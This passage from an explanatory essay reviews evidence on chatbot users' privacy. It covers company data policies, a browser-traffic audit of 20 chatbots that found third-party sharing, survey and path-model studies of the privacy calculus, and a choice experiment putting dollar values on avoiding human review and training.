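All five companies also promise in some form not to sell personal data. Christakis takes these promises seriously but distinguishes selling data from sharing it with contractors, such as cloud hosts and safety auditors, who must follow the company's instructions when using it. Users may care more about whether a stranger can read their chats than about this legal difference.

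OpenAI's advertising rules are fairly protective of someone in the woman's position. As of October 2026, OpenAI says it doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, give advertisers anyone's chats or show ads in temporary chats. But Christakis found in February that personalisation was on by default in the American test, so users had to find a setting to keep their past chats out of ad selection. Free users can also refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages and tools. It would be useful to know how many do, though that share would reflect dislike of ads as well as concern about data.

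#### Why experts cannot supply the odds either

People fear that a model trained on private conversations will repeat one to a stranger. Christakis cites work from Stanford and Yale in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. A private chat should be much harder to extract, because the researchers could prompt the model with known text from the book, while a stranger would have no text from the woman's conversation to use. Christakis found few public cases in which a mainstream chatbot had harmfully repeated an identifiable person's chat. The chance is probably very small, but nobody has published a usable figure.

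A careful user who asks a chatbot about privacy risks might get mixed advice and cannot rely on the answer. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low, extremely low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out of training or replacing real details with placeholders. He asked each chatbot only one question, and he does not treat the answers as facts about data handling because chatbots make things up.

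### What leaves the browser

A technical audit can check some of what the documents leave vague. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots. They made a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic between the browser and the internet until the chatbot finished answering. They chose the prompt because it combines a health matter with a hint about location.

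They then searched the recordings for chat content, such as the prompt, words from it, and the chat's title and web address. They also searched for identifying information, such as the test user's name, email address and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. Because websites often encode what they send, the team included compressed, encoded and scrambled versions of each item in the search. Finally, they checked who owned each receiving address and counted a recipient as a third party only if its owner was not the chatbot's owner.

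Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Gemini's place on that list depends on the definition, because it sent data to Google Analytics, which Google also owns. The total of 17 also covers very different kinds of exposure:

| What a third party received | Examples |
|---|---|
| Readable conversation text | Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity |
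| The prompt inside a map request | Genspark sent the full prompt to Google Maps |
| Words from the prompt, through the page title | Claude and Manus sent them to Intercom, a customer-support service |
| The address or identifier of the chat | 15 chatbots, to advertising, analytics or social media services |
| Name and email address | Claude and Mistral sent both to Intercom |
| A scrambled email address | Perplexity sent one to Singular, and SeaArt sent one to TikTok |

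The most serious exposure is of readable text. Clarity, a session-replay tool, records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can play back a visit. On a chatbot's page, that includes the conversation. On the same three sites, Clarity also received the test user's name and email address, because they appeared on the screen. One outside company could therefore connect a named person with a question about pregnancy.

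The 15 cases involving web addresses are less serious because an address does not contain the conversation. The recipient can still use it to read the chat if the chat is open to anyone with the link. Scrambling an email address protects users less than it seems to, because the same email always produces the same code. TikTok can therefore match a SeaArt user to her activity on any other site that sends it the code.

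None of this proves that anyone misused the data or even looked at it. A support service, for example, may need a customer's email address to reply. The team ran one prompt on each site and did not test phone apps. It used Chrome, which lacks the tracking protection built into Safari and Firefox, so the results could be too high for people who use those browsers. Recording browser traffic would also miss any data that a company later passes on from its own servers.

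#### Private chats

Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in the private or temporary mode of the seven chatbots that had one. They found no content or identity information going to any third party. This is good evidence that an easy protective action works, which a resigned user would doubt. The notices users see when they open a private chat deal mainly with storage, training and personalisation, so people may not know that the mode also reduces tracking, and would then underestimate how far it lowers p in the decision rule.

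The finding is limited because the recordings of private chats started only when the private session began, so they excluded traffic from any ordinary page the user had loaded first. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom receives the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loads, which might happen before the user switches to private mode. The three sites that sent readable conversations to Clarity were also not among the seven with a private mode, so their users could not take the step that worked elsewhere.

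#### Whether reading the policy would have helped

The team also compared the traffic with the 20 privacy policies. All of them disclosed purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but eight did not name the third parties the team had observed. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some of their recipients but left out Clarity, the one that received the conversations. Claude and OpenRouter listed a broad set of the third parties on their sites and described the data they shared.

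This adds to Solove's point that people don't have time to read every privacy notice. On those three sites, even a user who read every word would have missed the most important recipient. She might have felt more confident than someone who had read nothing, because a list of named companies looks complete.

### Practices, odds and beliefs

Audits can identify the practices that a well-informed calculation would have to include, such as who receives a conversation, how long a company keeps it and which uses are on by default. They don't supply p, the probability of harm, because knowing who receives a conversation doesn't show how likely harm is. The decision rule also depends on users' beliefs, which audits don't measure.

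This matters even for the claim that opaque processing creates ambiguity. A user who is certain that her chats are as confidential as a visit to the doctor feels no ambiguity. She puts p close to zero and discloses out of ignorance. Another user knows that companies store and review chats but has no idea how often anything goes wrong. She discloses because she estimates p at the midpoint of a wide range. Both users face the same hidden practices, and their network traffic would look identical.

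In March 2026, Christakis wrote that no large, nationally representative study had yet measured what chatbot users think happens to their conversations. Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking Genspark users whether any outside company receives the text of their chats and how sure they are, then comparing the answers with the recorded traffic. A confident "no" would suggest ignorance, while "I don't know" would suggest ambiguity.

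## Questionnaires that test the model

Most researchers who test the privacy calculus ask people what they believe about an AI feature, because they can't learn this from network traffic. Respondents read statements such as "I am concerned that generative AI platforms collect too much personal information" and rate their agreement, often from 1 to 5. Other statements cover the benefits they expect, their trust in the system and their willingness to disclose personal information.

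Researchers usually analyse the answers with structural equation modelling. They first combine several answers into one score for each concept, so that a single badly worded question matters less. They then draw a diagram with arrows between the concepts, for instance from concern to willingness and from trust to willingness. The researchers decide in advance which way the arrows point, and software estimates only how strong each one is.

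### How to read a path coefficient

The number on each arrow in the model is its path coefficient. For *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, Niu and Mazhar (2026) surveyed 1,034 people in China who used text chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Doubao. They estimated a path coefficient of −0.541 from privacy concern to intended disclosure.

The unit here is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If two users trust the chatbot equally and see it in the same way, but one is a standard deviation more concerned, the model predicts that her intention to disclose will be 0.541 standard deviations lower. In this sample, a standard deviation was 1.24 points for concern and 0.92 for intention, so 1.24 extra points of concern go with about half a point less willingness on a five-point scale.

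The path from trust to intention was only 0.095, although the correlation between them was 0.540. Trusting users also tended to be less concerned and to find the chatbot more empathetic, and in the model those other scores account for much of the difference in intention. Trust might still matter a lot if it makes people less concerned, but Niu and Mazhar did not include a path from trust to concern, so their model cannot test this.

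### What studies of AI features have found

The correlation between concern and intention in the Chinese sample was −0.733, so concern alone could account for about 54% of the variation in what people said they would disclose. In the meta-analyses described earlier, it accounted for under 2% of the variation in sharing. Chatbot users in China may differ from the people in older studies, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

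The wording explains part of the gap. One of the five concern statements was "I often think twice before providing my personal information to generative AI platforms". This is close to a statement about intended disclosure, so agreeing with it partly answers the later questions about willingness. Those questions also mention rewards, such as getting personalised services in return for sensitive data. The survey had no separate scale for benefits, so it can't show whether benefits or concern mattered more.

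Niu and Mazhar measured how far people thought the chatbot understood, valued and responded to them. People who scored higher on this perceived empathy were less concerned and more willing to disclose. In the model, its total effect on willingness to disclose is about 0.37, counting the direct path and the paths through trust and concern. People can't tell from a chatbot's manner who stores or reads the conversation, so if the model has cause and effect the right way round, a warm reply can lower concern without lowering the risk. People who already feel comfortable disclosing may also come to see the chatbot as more understanding.

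Qiu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure Intention in Generative AI*, measured benefits separately. They used ordinary multiple regression on answers from 302 people, 91% of whom were aged 18 to 35. Trust had the largest standardised coefficient (0.306), followed by privacy concern (−0.242) and expected personalisation benefits (0.182). Together the three accounted for about 29% of the variation in willingness to disclose information.

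Trust probably did better here partly because the two studies measured different kinds of trust. Qiu and colleagues asked whether generative AI would protect information and handle it as promised, while three of the four trust questions in the Chinese survey were about whether the chatbot's answers were believable or accurate. The woman with the lump could believe a chatbot's medical answer and still expect the company to mishandle her chat.

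The regression also gives a formula in ordinary scale points:

willingness = 2.368 − 0.253 × concern + 0.203 × benefit + 0.318 × trust

If the woman scores 5 for concern, 5 for benefit and 2 for trust, the formula predicts a willingness of 2.75, a little below the neutral midpoint of 3. If her concern were 2 instead of 5, the prediction would rise to 3.51. Even this large change in concern shifts the prediction by only about three-quarters of a point, less than the formula's typical error of about 0.9 points for an individual. Her decision to describe the lump would therefore be only weak evidence against the model, particularly as the survey asked about personal information in general and not about a medical worry like hers.

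The order of the three factors is less certain than the direction of their effects. The coefficients for trust and concern differ by 0.065 scale points, while the margin of error on each is about 0.11. Almost a quarter of the respondents had never used generative AI, so some were guessing how they would behave. One of the benefit questions asked whether personalisation justified disclosure, which is the judgement that the privacy calculus is supposed to explain.

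#### Advertisements based on conversations

Concern can also affect what people do after they disclose. *When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data* (2026) asked 435 social-media shoppers in Jordan to imagine telling an AI assistant about their preferences and budget, then seeing an advertisement that resembled the conversation. The more personalised they thought the advertisement was, the more valuable they found it (path coefficient 0.484) and the more concerned they were (0.200).

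The outcome in this survey was willingness to buy, so it doesn't show whether people would tell the assistant less next time. Concern lowered trust in the platform's algorithms (−0.330), and trust raised willingness to buy (0.573). Multiplying these gives the effect of concern through trust, −0.189. The corresponding figure for personalisation value is 0.212, so the benefit and the worry had effects of about the same size. However, the model had no direct path from concern to buying, so the estimate for concern excludes any effect that bypassed trust.

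People who rated the platform's explanations of its data use as clearer did not show a weaker link between personalisation and concern. This fits the idea that someone can understand a data flow and still object to it. But everyone read the same scenario and rated how clear they thought such explanations were, so the study didn't test the effect of a better notice.

#### Worried people may disclose less honestly

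*The Dual Role of Individualism in AI Chatbot Disclosure* (2026) reports a survey of 5,096 chatbot users in mainland China, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan and the United States. People who were more concerned about privacy did not disclose a narrower range of information (breadth) or less intimate information (depth). However, their disclosures were less honest and scored lower on valence, which usually means how positive or negative the information is. These results suggest that "disclosure" is too broad to treat as a single outcome.

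The woman could therefore describe her lump in full but give a false age. A survey that counted only the topics she discussed would show no effect of her privacy concerns, even though she had lied to protect herself. The false age might also lead to a worse answer, because the risk of breast cancer rises with age.

Chinese users disclosed the most and German users the least. People who behaved more individualistically disclosed more, but their privacy concern had a stronger negative link with honesty. People in more individualistic cultures disclosed less overall, and their concern had a weaker link with disclosure. The cultural comparison covers only five places, which also differ in their laws and available chatbots, so individualism may not explain the differences.

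| Sample | Outcome | Concern | Benefit | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,034 users in China | Intended disclosure | −0.541 | No separate measure | 0.095 |
| 302 mostly young people | Intended disclosure | −0.242 | 0.182 | 0.306 |
| 435 shoppers in Jordan | Intended purchase | −0.189, through trust | 0.212, through trust | 0.573 |
| 5,096 users in five places | Reported disclosure | Lower honesty and valence, no effect on breadth or depth | – | – |

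In both surveys that measured privacy concern, it lowered people's intention to disclose information, but concern had the stronger effect in one and trust in the other. Older research more consistently supports a role for trust. In the review by Peng and colleagues, 19 of the 22 studies that included trust linked it to more disclosure or more willingness to disclose.

### Mismatched questions

The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued that an attitude predicts a behaviour well only if the measures of both refer to the same action, target, context and time. A question about general worry over online data collection is therefore a poor match for telling a particular chatbot about a lump on your body.

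Masur (2023), in *Understanding the effects of conceptual and analytical choices*, examined how much such choices affect results. His data came from representative surveys of the European Union in 2011, 2015 and 2019, with almost 31,000 respondents in total. He used specification curve analysis, which means running the same test in many defensible ways, for example with different concern questions or control variables, and comparing the results.

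The choice of measure for concern accounted for about 55% of the variance in results between analyses, Peng and colleagues report. This figure does not measure how much of people's disclosure their concern explains. Questions that closely matched the behaviour gave stronger and more consistent effects, while broad questions gave smaller ones that were often not statistically significant. Two researchers could therefore study the same respondents and disagree about whether a privacy paradox exists because they measured concern with different questions.

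Respondents' age and the choice of control variables also affected the link between concern and disclosure. The link between concern and the use of privacy settings on social media depended less on such decisions. It was stronger among younger people and grew over time. This is another reason to keep protective action separate from disclosure.

Peng and colleagues looked for mismatches across 119 privacy calculus studies published between January 2018 and April 2023. They sorted costs, benefits and disclosures into four dimensions:

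- Informational: personal data, such as a name or a purchase history.
- Social: other people and relationships with them.
- Psychological: feelings, beliefs and intimate thoughts.
- Physical: the body and its surroundings, including health data and location.

One mismatched study measured costs with questions about both social and informational worries, but its disclosure questions covered only the social side. Of the 24 studies in which costs had no significant effect on disclosure, 16 (66%) had a mismatch. Among the studies that did find an effect, 26% had a clear mismatch, according to the review's full results. The review's summary gives 32%, but that figure seems to include studies whose questions were too poorly described to classify.

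Costs had a significant effect in 65 of the 70 studies whose questions matched (93%) and in 25 of the 41 whose questions didn't (61%). Matching seems to make finding an effect much more likely, though most mismatched studies found one anyway.

This supports Solove's prediction that the gap between attitudes and behaviour should shrink as questions get closer to the choice itself. But a researcher can also close the gap by asking nearly the same thing twice, as with the statement about thinking twice before providing information. In the lump example, a good question about concern would ask how much the woman worries that the company will keep or share her health details, not whether she hesitates to provide them.

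The idea that mismatched questions hide real effects fits benefits less well. Among 77 studies that found a significant effect of benefits, only 20 clearly matched the benefit to the disclosure, while 34 did not. It isn't obvious why mismatched questions would hide the effects of costs but not of benefits. Peng and colleagues suggest that benefits such as enjoyment work through quick feelings, while people think about costs more deliberately. They offer this as an idea for future research and don't test it in their review.

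Counting significant results is also fairly crude. Suppose the true correlation between concern and disclosure is −0.13 everywhere. A study with 200 people would find a significant effect a little less than half the time, and one with 1,000 people would almost always find it. Counting would make the studies appear to disagree even though they differ only in size. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by pooling the effect sizes and giving larger studies more weight.

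Pooling studies does not settle every argument, though. *Does the privacy paradox exist?* (Dienlin and Sun, 2021) criticised a 2020 meta-analysis that had concluded the paradox was real.

The review is also of limited use for understanding current AI features. Only 11 of the 119 studies dealt with AI-powered services, and the search ended in April 2023, before most research on generative AI. None examined what people disclose about someone else, such as the woman's mother.

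### Whether regression tests the trade-off

Researchers usually count the privacy calculus as supported if a standard regression finds a positive slope for benefits and a negative one for concern. Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh (2022), in *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right*, object that this tests two separate effects, not the difference between them.

They used response surface analysis, which starts from a longer equation:

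disclosure = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

X is the benefit score and Y is the concern score, each measured from the midpoint of its scale. The squared terms let an effect become stronger or weaker at high scores, and the XY term lets the effect of concern depend on the size of the benefit.

The difference b₁ − b₂ shows how disclosure changes when benefits rise and concern falls by the same amount, and the sum b₁ + b₂ shows how it changes when both rise by the same amount. If only the difference between benefits and concern mattered, b₁ − b₂ would be positive and b₁ + b₂ would be zero.

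Kezer and colleagues applied the method to three existing datasets. Small differences in the last digit come from rounding.

| Sample | Disclosure | b₁ (benefit) | b₂ (concern) | b₁ − b₂ | b₁ + b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 344 students in Turkey | Reported sharing on Twitter | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 561 people in Germany | Observed activity on a discussion site | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10, not significant |
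| 1,131 people in the Netherlands | Intended disclosure to websites | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

In the Turkish, Dutch and German samples, people who scored high on benefits and low on concern disclosed more than people with the opposite scores. In the Turkish and Dutch samples, people who scored high on both also disclosed more than people who scored low on both. Someone who saw only the concern scores might call this a paradox, because the more concerned group disclosed more. The German sample did not clearly show this second pattern, and Kezer and colleagues warn that the pattern may not be robust.

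The method improves on the usual test, but it doesn't prove that people subtract their concerns from the benefits. If benefits had a positive effect and concern had none, b₁ − b₂ would still be positive. The evidence for a trade-off therefore also depends on b₂, which was negative and significant in each sample. An ordinary regression also provides b₁ and b₂, so researchers could calculate both sums without the longer equation, whose extra terms added little in these datasets.

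For the formula from Qiu and colleagues, the calculation gives 0.456 for the difference and −0.05 for the sum. This is close to what a pure trade-off would produce, with benefits and concern having about equal and opposite effects. But this comparison depends on one point on the benefit scale being equivalent to one point on the concern scale, which nobody has shown.

### Intentions, timing and shared answers

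Most of these studies measure what people say they would do. Peng and colleagues counted 71 that measured intention or willingness to disclose and 32 that measured disclosure behaviour. They cite an estimate that intentions explain only 28% of the variance in behaviour, and a meta-analysis in which concern had a larger effect on intentions than on disclosure itself. The strong path in the Chinese survey may therefore overstate how much concern deters people from typing a question.

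The datasets from Kezer and colleagues show a similar difference. Benefits and concern together explained about 18% of the variation in reported sharing in Turkey and in intended disclosure in the Netherlands, but under 5% of the variation in observed activity in Germany. The countries and tasks also differed, so the form of measurement may not fully explain the gap. Experiments that record what people tell chatbots also suggest that disclosure can have different causes from the intention to disclose.

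A survey at a single point in time can't show whether concern changes disclosure or disclosure changes concern. The woman might become less worried after using a chatbot for a year without any visible harm, or more worried after an advertisement reminds her of an old conversation. A model in which disclosure affects concern could fit the same answers equally well. In the German study, people rated their concerns and the benefits they had received after a week on the site, so those who had posted more may have rated the benefits higher as a result.

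Dienlin and colleagues followed the same people over time. People who were more concerned shared slightly less than others, and the same person shared slightly less when more concerned than usual. But concern did not predict how much people shared six months later. The study is better evidence than a single survey that concern and sharing are linked, but it gives little support to the idea that worry has a lasting effect on sharing.

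The last problem is that the same questionnaire usually measures both the supposed cause and effect. Someone who tends to agree with every statement will make unrelated scales look related. *When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data* describes a check in which respondents also rated their preferences for how an interface looks, which have no obvious connection to privacy. Adjusting for those ratings changed the main paths by 0.004 or less.

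This makes it unlikely that the Jordanian results come from a general habit of agreeing with survey statements. The check is less useful for ruling out people's wish to be consistent. A respondent who has just said that she worries about her data may give a low score on the next question about sharing it, regardless of what she actually shares with a chatbot.

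## Surveys of what users fear, know, do and would pay

The questionnaires described so far mostly measure what people say they would disclose. They reveal less about what users know about their assistants and which protections they have tried. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month and asked about both. Zou also had them choose between hypothetical subscription plans to estimate roughly how much they would pay for privacy.

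About 80% of respondents rated their concern about how companies use their conversations at 4 or 5 out of 5. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Zou works for the company Profound and recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To make the sample resemble American AI users, Zou gave more weight to answers from underrepresented age groups and education levels. The share of concerned users stayed between 78% and 80% whichever weights Zou used. But weighting can't correct for who chooses to join Prolific. People who answer personal questions online for money may worry less about disclosure than others of the same age and education.

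### Whether knowledge matters more than concern

Zou counted how many of five protective tools each person had used: temporary chat, deleting the history, memory controls, using the assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. In a regression that held other characteristics constant, people who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations had used 0.34 more tools than people who didn't, and each extra point of concern went with 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that privacy behaviour is "an information problem, not a preference problem".

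The comparison is uneven because the two variables have different scales. Knowledge has two values, so 0.34 is the full difference between someone who knows the policy and someone who doesn't. Concern runs from 1 to 5, so 0.17 is the difference for one point, a quarter of the scale. Moving from 1 to 5 implies 4 × 0.167 = 0.67 more tools, about twice the effect of knowledge.

Comparing users across the full range of the scale overstates the importance of concern, though, because few users are at the bottom. A fairer measure is how much of the difference between users each factor explains. Zou reports t-statistics, which compare an estimate with its uncertainty, of 6.1 for knowledge and 5.8 for concern. These imply that each factor explains a little under 2% of the variation in tool use that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. By this measure, the two factors are about equally important,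 but neither is very important.

Concern may also matter more than we can tell from any regression on these users. When four in five people give nearly the same answer, differences in concern can't explain much of the variation in what they do, even if concern is why many of them do anything at all.

Together, the factors in the model account for 18% of the variation in the number of tools users have tried. Zou treats this as a sign that protection is only loosely related to any attitude, which seems right, but it is just as loosely related to knowledge. Two users with the same knowledge, concern, age and income can still differ widely in how many tools they have tried.

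A single survey also can't show that the knowledge came first. A user who already protects her privacy may learn the policy when she opens the settings to delete her history and notices the training switch. An interest in technology could lead people both to learn the policy and to protect themselves. Zou's list of tools also leaves out turning off training, the most direct response to learning that a company trains on chats.

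### What British users know and expect

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), did ask about turning training off. They also used Prolific, surveying 211 British adults who used chatbots at least monthly. They kept privacy out of the study's title and description to avoid attracting people who care about it. One author works at Google.

On average, participants had tried 1.4 of eight protective steps. The most common was deleting chats (31%), followed by removing sensitive details from prompts (27%). Only 15 people, or 7%, had opted out of training.

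Ignorance explains some of this, since only 61 people knew that they could opt out. But 15 people opted out, so at least 46 of those who knew did not. If everyone in the sample had known and had acted like those 61, the share opting out would have risen from 7% to at most about 25%. This is evidence against the idea that a lack of information is the main obstacle.

The likeliest reason is that training doesn't bother them much. Malki and colleagues described ten situations and asked participants whether they had heard of each one and how concerned they were about it. Training came last for concern, with 74% not at all or only slightly concerned. These are the results for five of the ten:

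| Situation | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read chats | 40% | 25% |
| Advertisers buy insights from health chats | 39% | 52% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions from budgeting chats | 20% | 59% |
| A cyberattack leaks chats and names | 52% | 63% |

Under the decision rule, even a small effort to opt out isn't worthwhile for a person who expects almost no harm from training, so her inaction can be explained without bias or resignation. The table also suggests how a paradox can arise even when people answer honestly. Someone who fears leaks and credit scoring will say she is very concerned about her data. A researcher may then count her failure to opt out of training as inconsistent, although opting out would do little about either fear. The mismatch here is between the worry and the remedy,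 whereas Peng and colleagues found one between measures of cost and disclosure.

Her calm about training could still come from a misunderstanding. 54% of participants correctly said that opting out stops future training but doesn't remove what the model has already learned, while 36% thought it also removes what the model learned from their data. About 43% expected that deleting their chats would remove what the model had learned from them, either immediately or within days. In fact, companies have no practical way to take one person's chats out of a trained model on request.

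This mistake makes delay seem harmless. If the woman with the lump believes she can withdraw her words from the model at any time, she has no reason to change the setting on Friday night. Present bias would also lead her to leave it alone, but correcting her belief might be enough to change her behaviour.

The remaining 10% thought the company would keep training on their data after they opted out. This low figure is close to a direct measure of resignation about this one setting. Resignation about data collection in general may be more common. In answers to open questions, 14 participants expressed distrust or cynicism, including one who wrote that even without the app, "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Some of the 14 had given up, but for others distrust was a reason to share less.

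Another British survey seems to contradict these figures. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Most were unaware that companies can train models on their data, whereas three-quarters of Malki's participants had heard of it. Half said they removed sensitive data from their prompts, compared with 27% in Malki's survey.

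News coverage of training between the two surveys might explain part of the first difference, but the questions also differed. Malki and colleagues briefly defined training at the start, then asked whether people had heard of companies doing it. Zou asked a harder question, about the respondent's own assistant, and 60% didn't know. Many people have apparently heard that chatbots learn from conversations but don't know whether theirs does.

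### Asking with and without a reason to disclose

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), surveyed 267 American chatbot users, whom they recruited through social media and their own contacts. About 60% were under 35 and most had a degree, so the results may not hold for American users in general. On five-point scales, participants averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data, 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handle it responsibly, and 2.18 for comfort with sharing personal information.

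These pessimistic scores came from people who had all used chatbots. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The British figure of 7% for opting out of training isn't directly comparable, because a person can review her settings and leave them as they are. But it is easy to say that one intends to look at the settings later, and Norberg's study of students showed how far such answers can differ from behaviour.

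The most useful difference between the two surveys is on health. In the American survey, 70% said they would hesitate to share medical information with a chatbot. Malki and colleagues told people to assume the information was relevant to their task, and only 21% were "not at all" willing to share their health and medical history. Another 32% chose the next-lowest answer.

Even if both groups count as hesitant, the total is 53%, well below 70%. The countries and samples differ, so this isn't a clean test, but the gap is what the privacy calculus would predict. Gumusel and colleagues asked about the downside of disclosure without mentioning the benefit, while Malki and colleagues included some of the benefit in the question. A person could give both answers without changing her mind. The woman with the lump might well tick "medical information" on a list of things she would hesitate to share,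 because nothing on the list reminds her of the question she would want answered.

### How many people both worry and disclose

All the earlier surveys in this section recruited people who had signed up to a panel or followed a link. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, mainly surveyed a panel of people invited at random, and added a random sample of prepaid mobile phone numbers. Random selection gives a better estimate of how common something is among all adults. The sample of 1,343 people has a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

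KFF found that 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. About a third of adults had used AI for health advice in the past year, and 41% of those users had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. These figures look like an example of the privacy paradox, in which people share information despite worrying about its privacy.

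But the two percentages describe different groups. About 13% of all adults had uploaded medical information. Of these, 65% were concerned, so about 8% of adults had both worried and uploaded. Only a quarter of the uploaders, or about 3% of adults, were *very* concerned. The concerned adults who had never uploaded medical information were behaving broadly in line with their worry.

The uploaders were also less worried than the other adults. About 65% of them were concerned, compared with 77% of all adults, which implies about 79% of the others. The privacy calculus predicts a gap in this direction, but the size of this one, 14 points, is uncertain because the poll included fewer than 200 uploaders.

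Survey results also depend on how the question treats the middle of the scale. KFF reports that most people who use AI for health are concerned about the privacy of medical information. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports on another random sample from June 2026, in which 71% of people who use chatbots for health said they would be at least somewhat comfortable sharing personal health information with one. A headline could accurately describe such users as either mostly worried or mostly comfortable, because many people are "somewhat" concerned and "somewhat" comfortable at once.

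#### The people who stay away

Surveys of chatbot users leave out people whose privacy concerns kept them from using chatbots at all. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults included them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults never used chatbots. Most of these non-users gave privacy as a reason, and only lack of interest was cited more often as a major reason.

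Not using a chatbot is the most complete protection available, but a survey of users excludes everyone who chooses it. Zou's finding that concerned users do little to protect themselves therefore applies only to people who had already decided to use an assistant. The link between concern and protection is probably stronger in the whole population.

It may not be much stronger, because a reason that people tick in a survey isn't always the one that decided their choice. Six in ten non-users also said lack of interest was a major reason. If a chatbot offers someone almost nothing, even a slight worry about privacy is enough to stop her from using it, and she can truthfully give both reasons.

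### How a choice experiment puts a price on privacy

Asking people directly what they would pay for privacy rarely works well, because most have never had to name a price. Zou instead ran a choice experiment in which each person chose six times between two imaginary AI plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether humans review the conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether the answers contain sponsored content.

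Suppose two otherwise identical plans differ in price and privacy: plan A costs $8 a month and allows human review, while plan B costs $18 and doesn't. Anyone who picks B pays an extra $10 a month to avoid human review. By varying the price gap across many people and choices, a researcher can find the gap at which the two plans are equally popular, which is the average value people place on avoiding human review.

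Zou estimated this with a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each plan a score:

V = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored answers + β₄ × price

Review, training and sponsored answers are 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The β for each feature is how much it adds to the score, so an unpopular feature has a negative β. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is then

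exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Dividing β₁ by β₄ gives the price cut that would make up for human review. In the published results, each extra dollar lowered the chance that someone would choose a plan by slightly more than 1 percentage point, and removing human review raised it by 11.6 points. Removing human review was therefore worth about as much as an $11.20 price cut.

| What the user avoids | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
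|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Zou built each respondent's choices around tasks that the respondent had reported doing. Respondents placed more value on avoiding training and human review when the task was more sensitive, as expected if people weigh possible harm. The value they placed on avoiding sponsored answers didn't rise with sensitivity, perhaps because people dislike advertisements in answers on any topic. These patterns are good evidence that respondents thought about their choices.

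Even so, respondents valued keeping reviewers out of non-sensitive chats at $9.45, or 62% of the value for highly sensitive ones. Expected harm can't easily explain paying that much to stop a stranger from reading a recipe request. Much of the value may instead reflect c, the discomfort of exposure itself, or an objection to who sees the chat, as contextual integrity would suggest. Some respondents may also have considered their other chats, since a monthly plan covers more than one task.

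The low value on training fits the British survey, where training was the least worrying of ten situations. But Zou's ranking covers only three features. British users were twice as likely to be quite or very concerned about companies selling insights from health chats as about staff reading those chats. If Zou had included a plan that let the company sell such insights, users might well have paid more than $11.20 to avoid it.

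#### How far to trust the prices

Nobody paid anything, and Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. Privacy was also much more on respondents' minds when they chose than it is in ordinary use. The description of each plan spelled out what the company would do with the data, which is normally unclear to users.

The choices were also fairly noisy. The published effects imply that if two plans differed only in human review, a little over 60% of people would pick the one without it. Few of the others can have wanted a stranger to read their chats, so many probably overlooked the feature or clicked at random. Random clicking shrinks the effects of price and privacy together, so it distorts the dollar values less than the percentages. Zou also left out the choices where people wanted neither plan, so the dollar values don't cover people who would rather go without an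 assistant than accept the terms or the price.

Other evidence on users' willingness to trade personal data is mixed. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that most respondents would not give up personal data for a more personalised or premium chatbot. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), which used real money, users on average bid more for a privacy label than theory predicted.

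All five companies that Christakis compared reserve the right to have people read consumer chats. Users of those plans can't show that they would pay to keep reviewers out, because nobody sells them that guarantee. The gap between a stated willingness to pay $11.20 a month and the 18% of users who had ever paid for more privacy is therefore not proof of hypocrisy.

Training is a better test because ChatGPT users can turn it off for free, and in the experiment avoiding it was worth $2.97 a month, or about $36 a year. Anyone who values avoiding training that much but leaves it on is missing a free benefit. Lack of knowledge probably explains much of this, since Zou found that 60% don't know whether their assistant trains on their chats. Information should help those people most. For users who do know, the average may be misleading. The most concerned users valued avoiding training at almost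 $7 a month, so many others must have valued it well below $2.97, and some may not have cared at all.

That difference also bears on Zou's argument about knowledge. Concern only weakly predicted how many tools people had used, but the most concerned users valued a ban on training at more than twice the average. Their concern was connected to their choices and was more than a vague unease.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

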